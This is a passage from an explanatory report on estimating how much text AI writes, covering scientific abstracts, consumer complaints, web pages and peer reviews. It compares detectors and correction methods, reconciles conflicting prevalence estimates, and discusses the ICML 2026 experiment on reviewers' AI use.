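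Liang and colleagues then applied the method to 1.12 million scientific papers from January 2020 to September 2024. At the end of that period, they found the highest share of AI text in computer-science abstracts, at 23%. Electrical engineering reached 18.0%, the Nature journals 8.9% and mathematics 7.7%. Computer scientists who posted at least three papers a year as first author had slightly more AI text in their abstracts than those who posted fewer (22.9% against 20.0%).

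### Dependence on the AI sample

The most serious objection to all these numbers is that $Q$ comes from text the researchers prompted models to write. Nobody knows which models real authors used or what they asked for, and the more the researchers' sample overuses words typical of AI, the lower the estimated AI share. In the two-word example, "notable" appeared in 50% of the AI sentences. If the researchers' prompt had put it in 80% of them, the same 1,000 sentences would have given an estimate of about 12%. If it had put the word in only 30%, the estimate would have been about 33%.

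Holzwarth and colleagues point to a real case of this. Two teams estimated the AI share of computer-science abstracts from early 2024 on arXiv, an online archive of papers. Geng and Trotta (2024) got 35% in *Is ChatGPT Transforming Academics' Writing Style?*, which analysed the abstracts of a million papers, while an earlier version of Liang and colleagues' study of scientific papers gave 18%.

Geng and Trotta had GPT-3.5 process real abstracts from before ChatGPT with the prompt "revise the following sentences", and recorded how much each word's frequency changed. "Significant" doubled in computer-science abstracts, for instance, while "is" fell by 14%. They then looked for the share of revised abstracts that best explained the changes in real abstracts since 2022. Instead of maximising a likelihood, they fitted a regression. Across the words $i$ in their set, it finds the $\eta$ that comes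 closest to satisfying

$$f_i - f_i^* = \eta\, f_i^*\, r_i$$

Here $f_i$ is the word's current frequency, $f_i^*$ its average frequency before ChatGPT, and $r_i$ the relative change that revision by GPT-3.5 causes. The left side is the change in real abstracts, and the right side is the change that a share $\eta$ of revised abstracts would produce.

Simply asking a model to revise a passage changes fewer words than having it rewrite the passage from an outline, which is how Liang and colleagues made their AI sample. The outline method would therefore give too low a figure if authors mostly asked for light revision, and the revision method would give too high a figure if they mostly had whole passages written for them. The two teams also measured different things, one the share of abstracts and the other the share of sentences. So 35% and 18% don't strictly contradict each other, but neither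 is simply "the AI share" of computer-science abstracts. Geng and Trotta call their own figure a relative value and note that more precise prompts could push it above 100%, which is impossible for a true share.

Liang and colleagues' main reply is a set of robustness checks on the review data. They built the AI sample with one prompt and tested the method on reviews generated with a very different prompt. It estimated the AI share at 22.2% when the true share was 25%. They also repeated the known-blend test with Meta's LLaMA-2 and Anthropic's Claude 2.1, and the errors were at most 4.2 percentage points. This second check is weaker than it looks, because they used text from the same model both to build the method and to test it. It shows that the method can work for other models, but not that a sample from one model gives accurate estimates for text from another.

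Another check used GPT-3.5 reviews as the AI sample and GPT-4 text in the blend. The method estimated a true AI share of 10% as 14.7%. Using the GPT-3.5 sample also raised the estimate for the real ICLR 2024 reviews from 10.6% to 16.3%. The researchers describe the two sets of results as consistent. Both show a sharp rise after ChatGPT's release, but the ICLR 2024 estimate is about 50% higher with the GPT-3.5 sample.

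The known blends help reconcile them. If reviewers used GPT-4, the GPT-3.5 version of the method would report 16.3% for a true share of 11% to 12%, close to the original estimate. If they used GPT-3.5, the true share would be about 15%. The checks narrow the range to about 10% to 15% of the review text, if reviewers had the model do substantial writing. They provide little information about reviewers who only asked it to polish a finished draft.

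### Complaints, press releases, job postings and the United Nations

The 2025 study applied the method outside science. For each type of document, the researchers collected human text from before ChatGPT, had GPT-3.5 condense it and then expand it again, and estimated the AI share of such documents over time.

| Corpus | Documents | Estimate in the second half of 2023 | Last estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
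| Complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | 687,241 | 15.3% | 17.7% (August 2024) |
| Company press releases | 537,413 | 24.3% on Newswire, 16.4% on PRNewswire | 23.8% and 16.5% (September 2024) |
| LinkedIn job postings | 304.3 million | just below 10% at small firms | data end in October 2023 |
| Press releases from UN country teams | 15,919 | 10.1% | 13.7% (July to September 2024) |

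The large corpora matter less than their size suggests, because each estimate used at most 2,000 documents a month (or a quarter, for the UN). Across all 304.3 million job postings, the AI share was 3% to 4%. The higher figure is for firms that posted no more than two jobs a year, which account for less than 0.5% of the postings. Among these firms, the share was 14.1% for those founded after 2015 and 4.0% for those founded before 1980. Large companies often reuse old job descriptions, so a low AI share in their postings doesn't mean that their staff avoided AI.

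The known blends suggest that the 17.7% estimate for complaints is slightly too high and that the true share is about 16%. The estimated share was higher in highly urbanised areas than elsewhere (18.2% against 10.9%), and slightly higher in areas where fewer people have degrees (19.9% against 17.4%). Liang and colleagues take the second difference as a sign that AI may help people whom companies would otherwise ignore.

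Template letters are a less hopeful explanation. *How the CFPB Complaint Database Was Overrun* (McKenna, 2026) compared all 3.8 million complaint narratives that the bureau had published since 2015 and found that a quarter were word-for-word copies of 204 letters. McKenna is a fraud analyst who published the work on a blog and had an AI model write up the results, so the exact figures need confirmation. But copying on anything near that scale would affect the estimates. If one person drafts a letter with AI and 5,000 people send it, the method counts 5,000 AI-written complaints. An old human-written template would have the same effect if it happened to contain the adjectives that the method associates with AI. Differences between places could then reflect which letters circulate there. The estimated AI share was 29.2% in Arkansas and 2.6% in West Virginia, a gap that is hard to explain by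 people's habits alone.

### Did growth stop in 2024?

Liang and colleagues report that AI writing spread quickly for most of 2023 and then levelled off. They offer two main explanations. Most people who wanted to use AI for these documents may already have been doing so, or newer models and more skilful users may have produced text too close to human writing for the method to detect. Because some AI text may have gone undetected, they suggest reading their estimates as a lower bound.

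The evidence for a plateau is weaker than this account implies. The job postings end in 2023, so they don't cover 2024. Of the other sources, only the press releases were flat. The UN share grew by a third in the year to September 2024, and the share in complaints rose by more than two points.

For the press releases, one of the researchers' checks favours the first explanation. If newer models no longer wrote like GPT-3.5, estimates based on a newer model's output should detect AI text that the original estimates missed. The researchers repeated the estimates with an August 2024 version of GPT-4, and the results were only slightly higher and followed the same trend. This doesn't rule out that companies had become better at editing AI drafts.

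Scientific papers also count against the idea that AI text was generally becoming undetectable. Scientists could use the same new models, yet the AI share of computer-science abstracts, estimated with the same method, still rose from about 18% in early 2024 to 22.5% that September. AI use in science had not reached saturation either. The AI share that Holzwarth and colleagues estimated for biomedical abstracts was more than twice as high in December 2025 as in 2024. Companies' press offices may have adopted AI earlier and reached a temporary ceiling, but nine months of flat estimates are weak evidence that they stayed there.

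The obvious test is to run the method on newer documents from the same four sources, but nobody seems to have published one. *The Adoption and Efficacy of Large Language Models* (2023), a separate study of the complaint database, also ends in 2024. A fair comparison may no longer be possible for complaints, because the corpus has changed. The bureau received about 3.2 million complaints in 2024 and 6.6 million in 2025, according to Orrick's *CFPB reports complaint volume doubled in 2025* (2026), and 88% of the 2025 total concerned credit or consumer reporting. McKenna found that three in five of the narratives from 2025 exactly matched another. A change in the AI share between 2024 and 2025 could therefore come from a new set of form letters.

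According to Orrick's *CFPB ceases publication of complaint narratives and visualizations* (2026), the bureau announced on 14 August 2026 that it would stop publishing the narratives, partly because it considers them unverified and misleading. Companies and UN teams still publish their press releases, so researchers could extend those two press-release series to the present, ideally with AI samples from the models people use now.

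## Running a detector over a sample of the web and correcting its errors

The mixture model needs a sample of AI text for each kind of document. That is practical for peer reviews or press releases, but the web has too many kinds of page, so researchers usually run a ready-made detector over a random sample of pages. The detectors that Liang and colleagues tried on single sentences in 2024 did very badly. Current ones do much better on whole pages, but their errors can still change an estimate by several percentage points, so the most careful studies measure those errors and correct for them.

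### How current detectors work

Most studies of the web use a trained classifier, a perplexity test or both. To build a classifier, developers collect texts by people, texts by AI and texts that AI has edited, and train a language model to tell them apart. Pangram, one such classifier, has a commercial version and a free version for researchers, open Pangram, which is based on a small language model from Meta. Open Pangram scores a text from 0 (fully human) to 1 (fully AI-generated). The classifier learns its rules from the training texts, so it is hard to know what a given score depends on.

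Binoculars, the best-known perplexity test, needs no labelled examples. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, so it can also measure how predictable an existing text is. For a text $s$ of $L$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_L$, the logarithm of the *perplexity* is the average surprise per token:

$$\log \text{PPL}(s) = -\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} \log P_1(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

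Here $P_1$ is the probability that the model assigns to the actual next token. Models tend to choose tokens to which they assign high probability, so AI text usually has a lower perplexity than human text. But perplexity also depends on the subject. *VietBinoculars* (2025), a Vietnamese version of the test, gives the example of asking a chatbot for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. The response contains such unlikely combinations of words that perplexity alone would suggest a human author.

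*Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (2024) solves this by bringing in a second model. At each point in the text, the test measures how surprising the first model's predictions are to the second model, whatever word actually follows. This average is the *cross-perplexity*:

$$\log \text{X-PPL}(s) = -\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} \sum_{v} P_1(v \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}) \log P_2(v \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

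The inner sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. The Binoculars score is the log-perplexity divided by the log-cross-perplexity, and a low score suggests AI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the capybara story has a log-perplexity of 2.7 and an ordinary human paragraph 2.5. Perplexity alone would rank the story as more human. But almost any sentence about a capybara astrophysicist is hard to predict, so the story's log-cross-perplexity is also high, say 3.2, while the paragraph's is 2.5. The story therefore scores 0.84 and the paragraph 1.0. With a typical threshold of about 0.90, the test classifies both correctly.

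The two approaches make different mistakes. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) ran open Pangram and Binoculars on several collections of texts of known origin.

| Texts | Flagged by open Pangram | Flagged by Binoculars |
|---|---|---|
| English, written entirely by AI | 72% | 73% |
| English, written by people together with AI | 94% | 34% |
| Other languages, written by AI | 36% | 15% |
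| English-only web pages from before 2022 | 4.5% | 3.0% |

The first three rows show sensitivity, and the last shows false alarms. The co-written texts come from current models, while most of the texts in the first row come from models of about 2023, so the high figure for co-written text doesn't mean that a little human help makes AI easier to detect.

Binoculars can miss text from new models. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) describes a Binoculars-based system for finding websites that consist mostly of AI text. On test sites built for the study with nine models released in 2026, the system missed every site made with five of the models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. In a small test, the commercial version of Pangram correctly classified all 1,320 pages, half of them new AI-written posts and half pages from 2014, but it cost over 300 times as much to run. Both kinds of detector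 can also misclassify text by non-native writers and miss deliberately disguised AI text.

### Correcting the flagged share

If researchers know a detector's sensitivity and specificity, they can work back from the share of pages it flags to the share that contains AI text. Let $\theta$ be the true share, $f$ the flagged share, $se$ the sensitivity and $sp$ the specificity. The detector correctly flags a fraction $se$ of the AI pages and wrongly flags a fraction $1 - sp$ of the human ones, so

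$$f = \theta\, se + (1-\theta)(1-sp)$$

Multiplying out and collecting the terms with $\theta$ gives

$$f + sp - 1 = \theta\,(se + sp - 1)$$

and therefore

$$\theta = \frac{f + sp - 1}{se + sp - 1}$$

Epidemiologists use this formula, the Rogan–Gladen correction, to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. It is equivalent to the formula for marker words, with a detector's flag in place of the word. But researchers can measure a detector's sensitivity by testing it on AI text, so they don't have to assume the highest possible value.

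Suppose a detector flags 10% of pages. The true share depends heavily on its error rates:

| Sensitivity | Specificity | True share of AI pages |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 99% | 11.4% |
| 50% | 99% | 18.4% |
| 80% | 95% | 6.7% |
| 80% | 90% | 0% |

In the first row, the calculation is (0.10 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.99 − 1), or 0.09 / 0.79. If a detector misses half of the AI pages, the flagged share is much too low. In the last row, false alarms on human pages could account for every flag. If a detector flags human and AI text equally often, the denominator is zero and the flagged share contains no information about AI use.

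The correction works only if the detector's error rates apply to the pages in the sample. Researchers can measure specificity on old web pages, but for sensitivity they often rely on test collections that other teams built from essays, news and scientific papers.

### Common Crawl as a sample of the web

No list of all web pages exists, so researchers sample from an archive. Most use Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has saved copies of public web pages since 2008. About once a month it publishes a snapshot, averaging 2.7 billion pages. Each snapshot comes with an index, so researchers can draw pages at random and know how likely each one was to be chosen. Snapshots from before 2022 also provide human-written pages for measuring how often a detector mistakes human writing for AI writing. AI developers train their models on text from this archive, which is another reason to find out how much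 of it AI wrote.

Common Crawl's crawler can't reach pages behind logins or paywalls, text inside apps, or sites that block crawlers, so most large social media platforms are missing. He and Govindan add that the crawler doesn't run pages in a browser, so it captures little text from pages that load their content with scripts. Researchers then usually drop short texts, including single comments and product reviews, because detectors are unreliable on them. The remaining sample is mostly longer text from openly accessible sites, and every page counts equally regardless of how many people read it.

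### The Pew estimate: 10% of English pages

For the Pew Research Center study *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) randomly sampled 10,000 English-language pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots between January 2021 and July 2026, 490,000 in all. They ran open Pangram on each page and counted it as showing significant signs of AI if it scored at least 0.2. They chose this low threshold to include human text that AI had substantially edited and to match the verdicts of Pangram's commercial version.

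In the July 2026 snapshot, 10% of pages reached the threshold. Among pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release, 35% did. Only 10% to 15% of pages have a publication date in their code, and these are not a random sample, so the 35% figure applies to dated pages rather than to all new pages on the web.

The 10% is the uncorrected share of pages flagged. Open Pangram flagged about 1% of pages in snapshots from before ChatGPT, which suggests a specificity of about 99%. The first two rows of the table above therefore apply. Bestvater and colleagues don't report a sensitivity, but the true share would be 11.4% if the detector finds 80% of AI pages and 18.4% if it finds half.

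They did compare open Pangram with Pangram 3.3, a commercial version, on 62,370 of the pages. The two agreed on 96% of them. This is less impressive than it sounds. Two detectors that each flagged 5% of pages at random would agree on about 90%, simply because both would leave most pages unflagged. *Cohen's kappa* measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

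Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 0 if two detectors agree no more often than chance and 1 if they always agree. For the two versions of Pangram, kappa was 0.61 and observed agreement was 96%, which implies a chance agreement of about 90%. The two versions therefore agreed about 6 percentage points more often than expected by chance, out of a possible 10.

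If the two versions flagged the same number of pages, these figures imply that each flagged about 54 in every 1,000. Both flagged the same 34 pages, and each flagged another 20 that the other did not. A flag on a single page is therefore weak evidence, even though both versions would give the same total. That total could still be wrong, because one company developed both versions and they may miss the same texts.

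### A larger estimate: 24% of pages in all languages

Visokay and colleagues published a much higher figure in October 2026. They analysed 5.1 million pages in every language from 71 Common Crawl snapshots taken between January 2019 and August 2026, and estimated that 24% of pages in the last snapshot contained text written or edited by AI. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between February 2023 and January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year from then until August 2026.

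They wanted to compare well-known sites with obscure ones, but a simple random sample would have contained too few pages from well-known sites. They therefore ranked sites by PageRank, a score that is higher for sites with many links from other well-linked sites, and divided them into six tiers. From each snapshot they took all of the roughly 900 sites in the top tier and a random sample of sites from each of the others, then picked pages at random within each site. In the final estimate, they weighted every group of pages by its actual share of the snapshot so that the extra pages from well-known sites didn't distort the total.

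The most central tier of sites, which includes Wikimedia, Harvard and the European Union, had the least AI text, at 11.6% of pages. In the lowest tier, which contains 90% of all sites, the share was 27.5%. Typical sites in the two lowest tiers belong to a Swedish rabbit breeder, a dog-walking service in Louisville and a French roofing contractor. These two tiers account for 71% of pages and 79% of the growth since the end of 2021. Differences in language, page length or type of web address explain almost none of the gap between tiers.

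The pattern fits what He and Govindan found about the owners of sites that consist mostly of AI text. Many of these sites belonged to small businesses like plumbers and clinics, and about 80% had a clear financial purpose, such as selling a service or showing advertisements, compared with 60% of other sites. The pattern also means that AI text probably makes up a smaller share of what people read than of what is online, since central sites tend to attract more readers. Someone who followed links at random would spend about 30% of the time on the top tier, which has about 4% of the pages.

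Visokay and colleagues corrected for detector errors more thoroughly than any earlier study of the web. They divided pages into groups by language, length, tier and type of address, and estimated every group's AI share and error rates in a single statistical model, rather than applying the formula once to the total. They estimated the false-alarm rates from 30 snapshots from before 2022, assuming that practically nothing in them came from AI. To check this, they ran Pangram 4, a newer commercial version, on 20,100 of the old pages. Open Pangram had flagged 1,593 of these pages. Pangram 4 flagged only two, neither of which was among the 1,593, so Open Pangram's flags appear to be false alarms.

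The sensitivity estimates come from test collections, excluding any that a detector had seen in training. Including those collections would have raised open Pangram's apparent sensitivity on fully AI-generated English text from 73% to 90% and made the estimated AI share about a fifth too low.

The published range for August 2026, 22.9% to 24.4%, is nevertheless much too narrow. After 2021, a rise in flagged pages can mean more AI text or more false alarms, for example because people have begun to write more like chatbots or site templates have changed. No data from the web can fully separate the two. Visokay and colleagues assume that the detectors' specificity changed only once, at the start of 2022. In a trial on part of the data, they let it drift instead. This version fitted about as well, but its estimate of the AI share at the end of the series ranged from 9% to 22%, depending on how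 much drift they allowed.

In practice, the 24% estimate also depends almost entirely on one detector, open Pangram. The team tested five detectors and used two, open Pangram on all pages and Binoculars on those with English text. But in the latest snapshots, Binoculars flags only 8% to 13% of the pages that open Pangram flags, and according to the model, Binoculars is barely better than chance on web pages. That would be expected if many pages come from the new language models whose text Binoculars misses.

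The estimate is least reliable for pages that combine English with another language. They make up a quarter of the pages studied, and open Pangram wrongly flagged 28.5% of such pages from before 2022. Their estimated AI share in 2026 is 20.2%, which is lower than the false-alarm rate the model has to correct for. The estimate for English-only pages, 32.8%, is more reliable and hardly changes between versions of the model.

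### Why the two estimates differ

Both teams used the same detector on the same archive, one month apart, but their estimates were 10% and 24%. Language makes the gap harder to explain, because Pew's 10% covers only English pages, where AI text is more common than elsewhere. The other team's figure for English pages is 32.8%.

The biggest known cause of the difference is which pages the researchers counted. Visokay and colleagues stripped out menus, login forms and other standard elements, and kept only pages with at least 500 characters of main text. About 58% of the pages in the archive qualify. Bestvater and colleagues sampled from all English pages and gave the detector the whole text of each. Many of those pages have hardly any prose that AI could have written, which lowers the percentage. If 58% of English pages also qualified and none of the others contained AI text, Visokay and colleagues'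 estimate of 32.8% would fall to about 19%.

Visokay and colleagues estimate that, without their length requirement and text extraction, open Pangram would flag 13% to 19% of English pages. The Pew figure of 10% is below this range, although they write that the range "brackets" it, so at least 3 percentage points of the gap remain unexplained.

Different thresholds could explain some of the rest. Visokay and colleagues set theirs so that open Pangram would wrongly flag 1% of human texts in a test collection, but it wrongly flagged 4.5% of English-only web pages from before 2022. With the Pew settings, the rate on pages from that period was about 1%. The choice of pages again explains part of this difference, but the difference also suggests that the Pew threshold is stricter in practice and misses more of the text that was lightly edited. Menus and footers, which the Pew team left in, may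 also hide AI passages by making the whole page look more human.

The missing error correction is unlikely to be the main reason for the difference between 10% and 32.8%. Assuming a specificity of 99%, correcting for errors would raise the 10% to 32.8% only if open Pangram detected just 28% of AI pages, and it detected a much larger share in every English test.

The larger study has the more sensible denominator for estimating how much of the web's prose involves AI, because it leaves out pages with little text, such as login forms. Its total for all languages is less certain than its figure for English. The Pew figure is better understood as the chance that a random English page in the archive shows clear signs of AI, whether or not the page has much text.

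### New pages and existing pages

Many of the pages in the July 2026 snapshot predate ChatGPT, so the AI share of all pages is much lower than the AI share of new ones. Several teams have tried to measure new pages alone.

In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) drew 33 monthly samples between August 2022 and May 2025 from the Internet Archive, another large collection of saved web pages. They took the oldest saved copy of each page and ran a commercial version of Pangram on its longest paragraph if that had at least 100 words. *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, by the marketing agency Graphite, covers 55,400 English articles from Common Crawl dated between January 2020 and March 2026. Graphite ran three commercial detectors and averaged the results, counting an article as AI-written if AI had written most of it. He and Govindan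 judged whole sites by running Binoculars on 15 pages from each.

| Study | Unit and period | AI share |
|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release, July 2026 snapshot | 35% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | English pages first archived in the first half of 2025 | up to 35% |
| Graphite | English articles published in the first quarter of 2026 | 50% |
| He and Govindan | English sites first archived from January to July 2026 | at least 21% |

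The two 35% figures agree less closely than they appear to. The Pew figure covers everything published since the end of 2022, including the early months when few people used chatbots, so the share among its most recent pages must be higher. The other figure covers pages first archived in a given month. Some of those are older pages that the archive had only just found, so the AI share of newly published pages would also be higher.

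Dolezal and colleagues did not correct for the detector's errors. They report that Pangram was perfectly accurate on texts of more than 50 words, but they tested it on only 20 human and 20 AI texts in each length range. A detector that wrongly flags 10% of human texts would have about a one in eight chance of making no mistakes on 20 of them. There is better evidence that Pangram rarely flags human texts, since it flagged almost nothing from the months before ChatGPT.

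Graphite tested its detectors on many more texts. They wrongly flagged 1.4% to 1.8% of 15,700 articles from before ChatGPT, and on average missed at most 2% of 6,000 articles that the agency generated with three models. Correcting for these error rates changes the 49.9% by only a fraction of a point. However, the AI test articles came straight from a model, and Graphite didn't check how well the detectors find AI drafts that a person has reworked. According to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026), many articles now mix human and AI writing. If the detectors found only 80% of published AI articles, the true share would be about 62%.

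The figure for sites is lower because a site counts only if most of its text is AI-generated. Judging 15 pages together makes this method very cautious, and it wrongly flagged only 0.12% of human-written test sites. But the share reached 25.0% among sites first archived in the first half of 2025 and has since fallen, a decline that He and Govindan suspect came from site owners switching to models that Binoculars can't detect.

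These studies also disagree about the trend. Graphite found that the AI share of new articles reached 48% within two years of ChatGPT's release and has stayed near 50% since early 2025. Visokay and colleagues found that the AI share of all pages has grown faster since then. The findings are partly compatible, because the share among all pages can rise while the share among new pages stays constant. Suppose that new pages replace a fifth of the web each year, that half of them contain AI text, and that the share among all pages starts at 10%. That share rises to 18% after one year (0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 50%), 24.4% after two and 29.5% after three. The gains shrink each year, however, so a constant share among new pages does not explain the faster growth.

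But in this example, growth slows from 8 points a year to about 6 and then 5, whereas Visokay and colleagues found that it nearly doubled, so something else must have changed too. Shop pages and company sites may have caught up with articles, or owners may be rewriting old pages with AI. People may also be publishing more. Among sites that appeared in Bing search results, He and Govindan found that those consisting mostly of AI text typically had 2.3 times as many newly archived pages after ChatGPT's release as before it, while other sites had 0.7 times as many. More false alarms would produce the same acceleration without any change in AI use.

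Graphite suggests that AI-written articles levelled off because companies found that they do badly in search engines. The Bing results give that explanation little support. He and Govindan ran 10,000 how-to searches on Bing in 2025, and for 64% of them the top 20 results included at least one site made up mostly of AI text. These sites had a median rank of 12, compared with 11 for the rest. However, the comparison leaves out sites that never reached the top 20, and Google may treat AI text differently.

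## Peer reviews as a test of the estimates

Nobody knows how much of the web AI wrote, so it is hard to tell which of two conflicting estimates is better. Estimates for peer reviews can be checked in more ways. ICLR, the machine-learning conference whose reviews Liang and colleagues studied, publishes its reviews, including those of rejected papers. Conferences also set rules on AI use. Some ban it, others allow help with language or background reading, and ICLR required its 2026 reviewers to disclose any use. Organisers know who the reviewers are, so they can randomly assign them different rules and ask them afterwards what they did.

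### One in five reviews at ICLR 2026

In late 2025 Pangram Labs, which makes the Pangram detector, analysed all 75,800 reviews of ICLR 2026 submissions and labelled 15,899 of them (21%) as fully AI-generated. The mixture model's estimate of the AI share of the text in ICLR 2024 reviews was about 11%.

Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, checked Pangram's labels against complaints from authors. They searched 159,775 author comments and found 58 cases in which authors accused a reviewer of submitting an AI-written review. Pangram had labelled 50 of these reviews fully AI-generated and only two fully human. If the authors had accused reviewers at random, about 12 of the 58 would have had the AI label.

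This evidence is encouraging but limited. Authors tend to notice crude cases, such as reviews with invented citations. Pangram Labs put its labels for individual reviews online, so some authors may have looked them up before complaining. The check also can't show how many of the other 15,849 flagged reviews people wrote themselves.

### What the detector counts as AI-generated

The bigger problem is that the meaning of "fully AI-generated" is unclear when a person and a model both worked on a review. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (Saha, Juneja and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on 50,156 reviews of known origin. The study started with 3,499 reviews that people wrote for conferences between 2013 and 2017. Language models then polished these reviews, expanded their main points into new reviews, or wrote reviews from scratch. The table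 shows how often Pangram and GPTZero, another commercial detector, labelled each kind as AI-generated in the harder part of the test, which used newer models and more varied prompts.

| How the review came about | Pangram | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| A person wrote it | 0% | 1.0% |
| A person wrote it and a model polished it | 3.1% | 3.4% |
| A model expanded a person's main points | 92.6% | 89.4% |
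| A model wrote it from the paper and the reviewing guidelines | 97.0% | 96.0% |

Both detectors also have a "mixed" label, but they apply it very differently. Pangram labelled 74.7% of the polished reviews as human, while GPTZero labelled only 10.5% as human. Detectors that agree on purely human and purely AI text could therefore give very different shares of human-written reviews at a conference where many reviewers polish their drafts.

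Saha and colleagues warn that the 21% figure for ICLR probably includes reviews that people made a real contribution to. Their results suggest that careful polishing, in which the model sees only the review and is told to preserve its content, accounts for little of that figure. If every ICLR reviewer had written a review and then had a model polish it this way, Pangram would have labelled only about 3% as fully AI-generated. But when the researchers also gave the model the paper, or didn't tell it to preserve the content, it often added new points, and Pangram labelled around a fifth of the reviews polished like this as AI.

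Reviews that a model expanded from a reviewer's notes are the most important ambiguous case. The main points averaged 163 words and the finished reviews 679, so the model wrote most of the text, although the reviewer supplied the main opinions. Pangram almost always classifies such reviews as AI-generated. The 21% is therefore best read as the share of reviews in which a model wrote most of the text, whoever supplied the opinions.

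### Judging the opinions instead of the wording

*Sem-Detect* (Duarte, Tufts and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector that tries to identify whether a person or a model supplied the opinions in a review. It relies on the fact that different models tend to raise the same points about a paper, while human reviewers raise more varied ones. In a test on 60 papers, Baumann and colleagues similarly found that AI reviews of the same paper resembled each other more than human reviews did.

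Sem-Detect uses a language model to split a review into claims, and keeps the evaluations, suggestions for improvement and questions. It compares each one with the claims in three AI-written reviews of the same paper and records the closest match. The average similarity was typically about 0.73 for AI-written reviews and 0.64 for human ones, where 1 is the maximum. When a model rewrote a human review, the average stayed near 0.64. Sem-Detect combines these scores with measures of wording, such as perplexity, to classify each review as human, AI-generated or AI-refined (written by a person, then rewritten by a model).

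Duarte and colleagues ran Sem-Detect on the reviews of about 600 papers from ICLR 2026 and compared the results with those of EditLens, the method behind Pangram's current detector.

| Label | Sem-Detect | Pangram's method |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated | 5% | 24% |
| AI-refined | 61% | 32% |
| Human | 34% | 44% |

Nobody knows the true origin of these reviews, so the comparison can't show which method is right. But Sem-Detect's errors explain some of the difference. In tests on reviews of known origin, it labelled only 64% of human reviews as human and 35% as AI-refined. If it made errors at the same rate at ICLR, where it labelled 34% of reviews as human, then people would have written about half of the reviews without AI, slightly more than Pangram's method found.

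Errors explain much less of the gap between the two estimates for AI-generated reviews. Sem-Detect recognised only about two thirds of AI-written reviews from models that weren't in its training data. Correcting for that would raise its estimate from 5% to about 8%, still only a third of the 24% from Pangram's method.

Much of the remaining gap probably arises because the methods distinguish AI writing from AI editing differently. If a reviewer types a few blunt criticisms and asks a model to turn them into a full review, Pangram would almost certainly label the result AI-generated because of its wording. Sem-Detect would probably label it AI-refined because the criticisms came from a person. Both labels are defensible, so the share of "AI-generated" reviews can be 5% or 24% without either figure being a counting error.

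The two methods' estimates are closer for the share of reviews with any AI use, at 66% for Sem-Detect and 56% for Pangram's method. The first figure is probably too high, because Sem-Detect misclassifies many human reviews as AI-refined. The second may be too low, because Pangram usually labels carefully polished reviews as human.

Better test data may come from reviewers. ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews*, which applies to its 2027 conference, requires anyone who uses AI on a review to also submit their original text and their exchanges with the model. If researchers get access to this material, they can test detectors on reviewers' actual use of AI rather than on simulations.

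### The ICML 2026 experiment

In 2026, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) tried two rules for reviewers' use of language models at the same time. One group could not use them at all. The other could use them to understand papers and related work and to polish their own text, but not to judge a paper or draft a review. Kim, Deng and colleagues worked with the organisers to study the results in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026).

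The organisers respected people's preferences where they had them. The authors of 29% of papers insisted on the ban, and the rest accepted either policy. Among reviewers, 16% preferred the ban, 34% preferred the permissive policy and half had no preference. That left enough room to randomise both papers and reviewers:

- **Papers:** The organisers took the 16,877 papers whose authors accepted either policy and moved a random tenth of them to the ban. Only reviewers under the ban could assess these 1,686 papers. The other 15,191 kept the permissive policy, but some of their reviewers were also under the ban.
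- **Reviewers:** The organisers took reviewers who had no preference and whose papers all allowed the permissive policy. They randomly put 1,008 under the ban and 912 under the permissive policy. Kim and colleagues then compared reviews of the 940 papers that had at least one reviewer from each group.

The choice of policy had almost no effect on scores, reviewers' confidence or final decisions, though reviews were 5% to 7% longer under the permissive policy. Kim and colleagues ran Pangram on 500 reviews from each of the two randomised groups, and it labelled 48.2% as human-written under the ban and 35.4% under the permissive policy. Because reviewers were assigned at random, the policy must have caused this difference, apart from sampling error. The ban reduced the share of reviews with signs of AI by only about a fifth, from about 65% to 52%.

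In July 2026, after the review process had ended, Kim and colleagues sent an anonymous survey to reviewers and to the committee members who oversee them. They received 1,486 responses, including 732 from reviewers who said they had been under the ban and 425 from reviewers under the permissive policy. Here are their answers alongside Pangram's results for a broader sample of reviews:

| Policy | Reviews that Pangram labelled human-written | Reviewers who reported no AI use |
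|---|---|---|
| Ban | 52.2% | 77.5% |
| Permissive | 37.0% | 8.5% |

The two columns aren't perfectly comparable, because the Pangram figures group reviews by the paper's policy, and papers under the permissive policy also had reviewers under the ban. When reviews are grouped by the reviewer's own policy, the human-written share was 47% to 59% under the ban and 29% to 37% under the permissive policy, depending on which policy the reviewers had wanted. The survey and the detector still disagree under both policies, but in opposite directions.

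### More signs of AI than reviewers admitted

Under the ban, 22.5% of reviewers said they had used AI, but about 48% of reviews showed signs of it. The difference in units makes the gap harder to explain. Reviewers wrote about five reviews each, and anyone who used AI on just one should have answered yes. The share of reviewers who reported using AI should be at least as high as the share of reviews with signs of it, but it was less than half as high.

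False flags could explain the gap only if Pangram wrongly flagged about a third of human-written reviews. In Saha and colleagues' test, it flagged none of the old human reviews as AI or mixed. That result may understate Pangram's error rate, because Pangram may have seen those reviews in training and people may have picked up phrases from chatbots since the reviews were written. But an error rate of one third would still be very surprising.

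Some reviewers may have answered no in good faith. The ban exempted inadvertent use of AI in tools such as grammar checkers and search engines, which people may not think of as language models.

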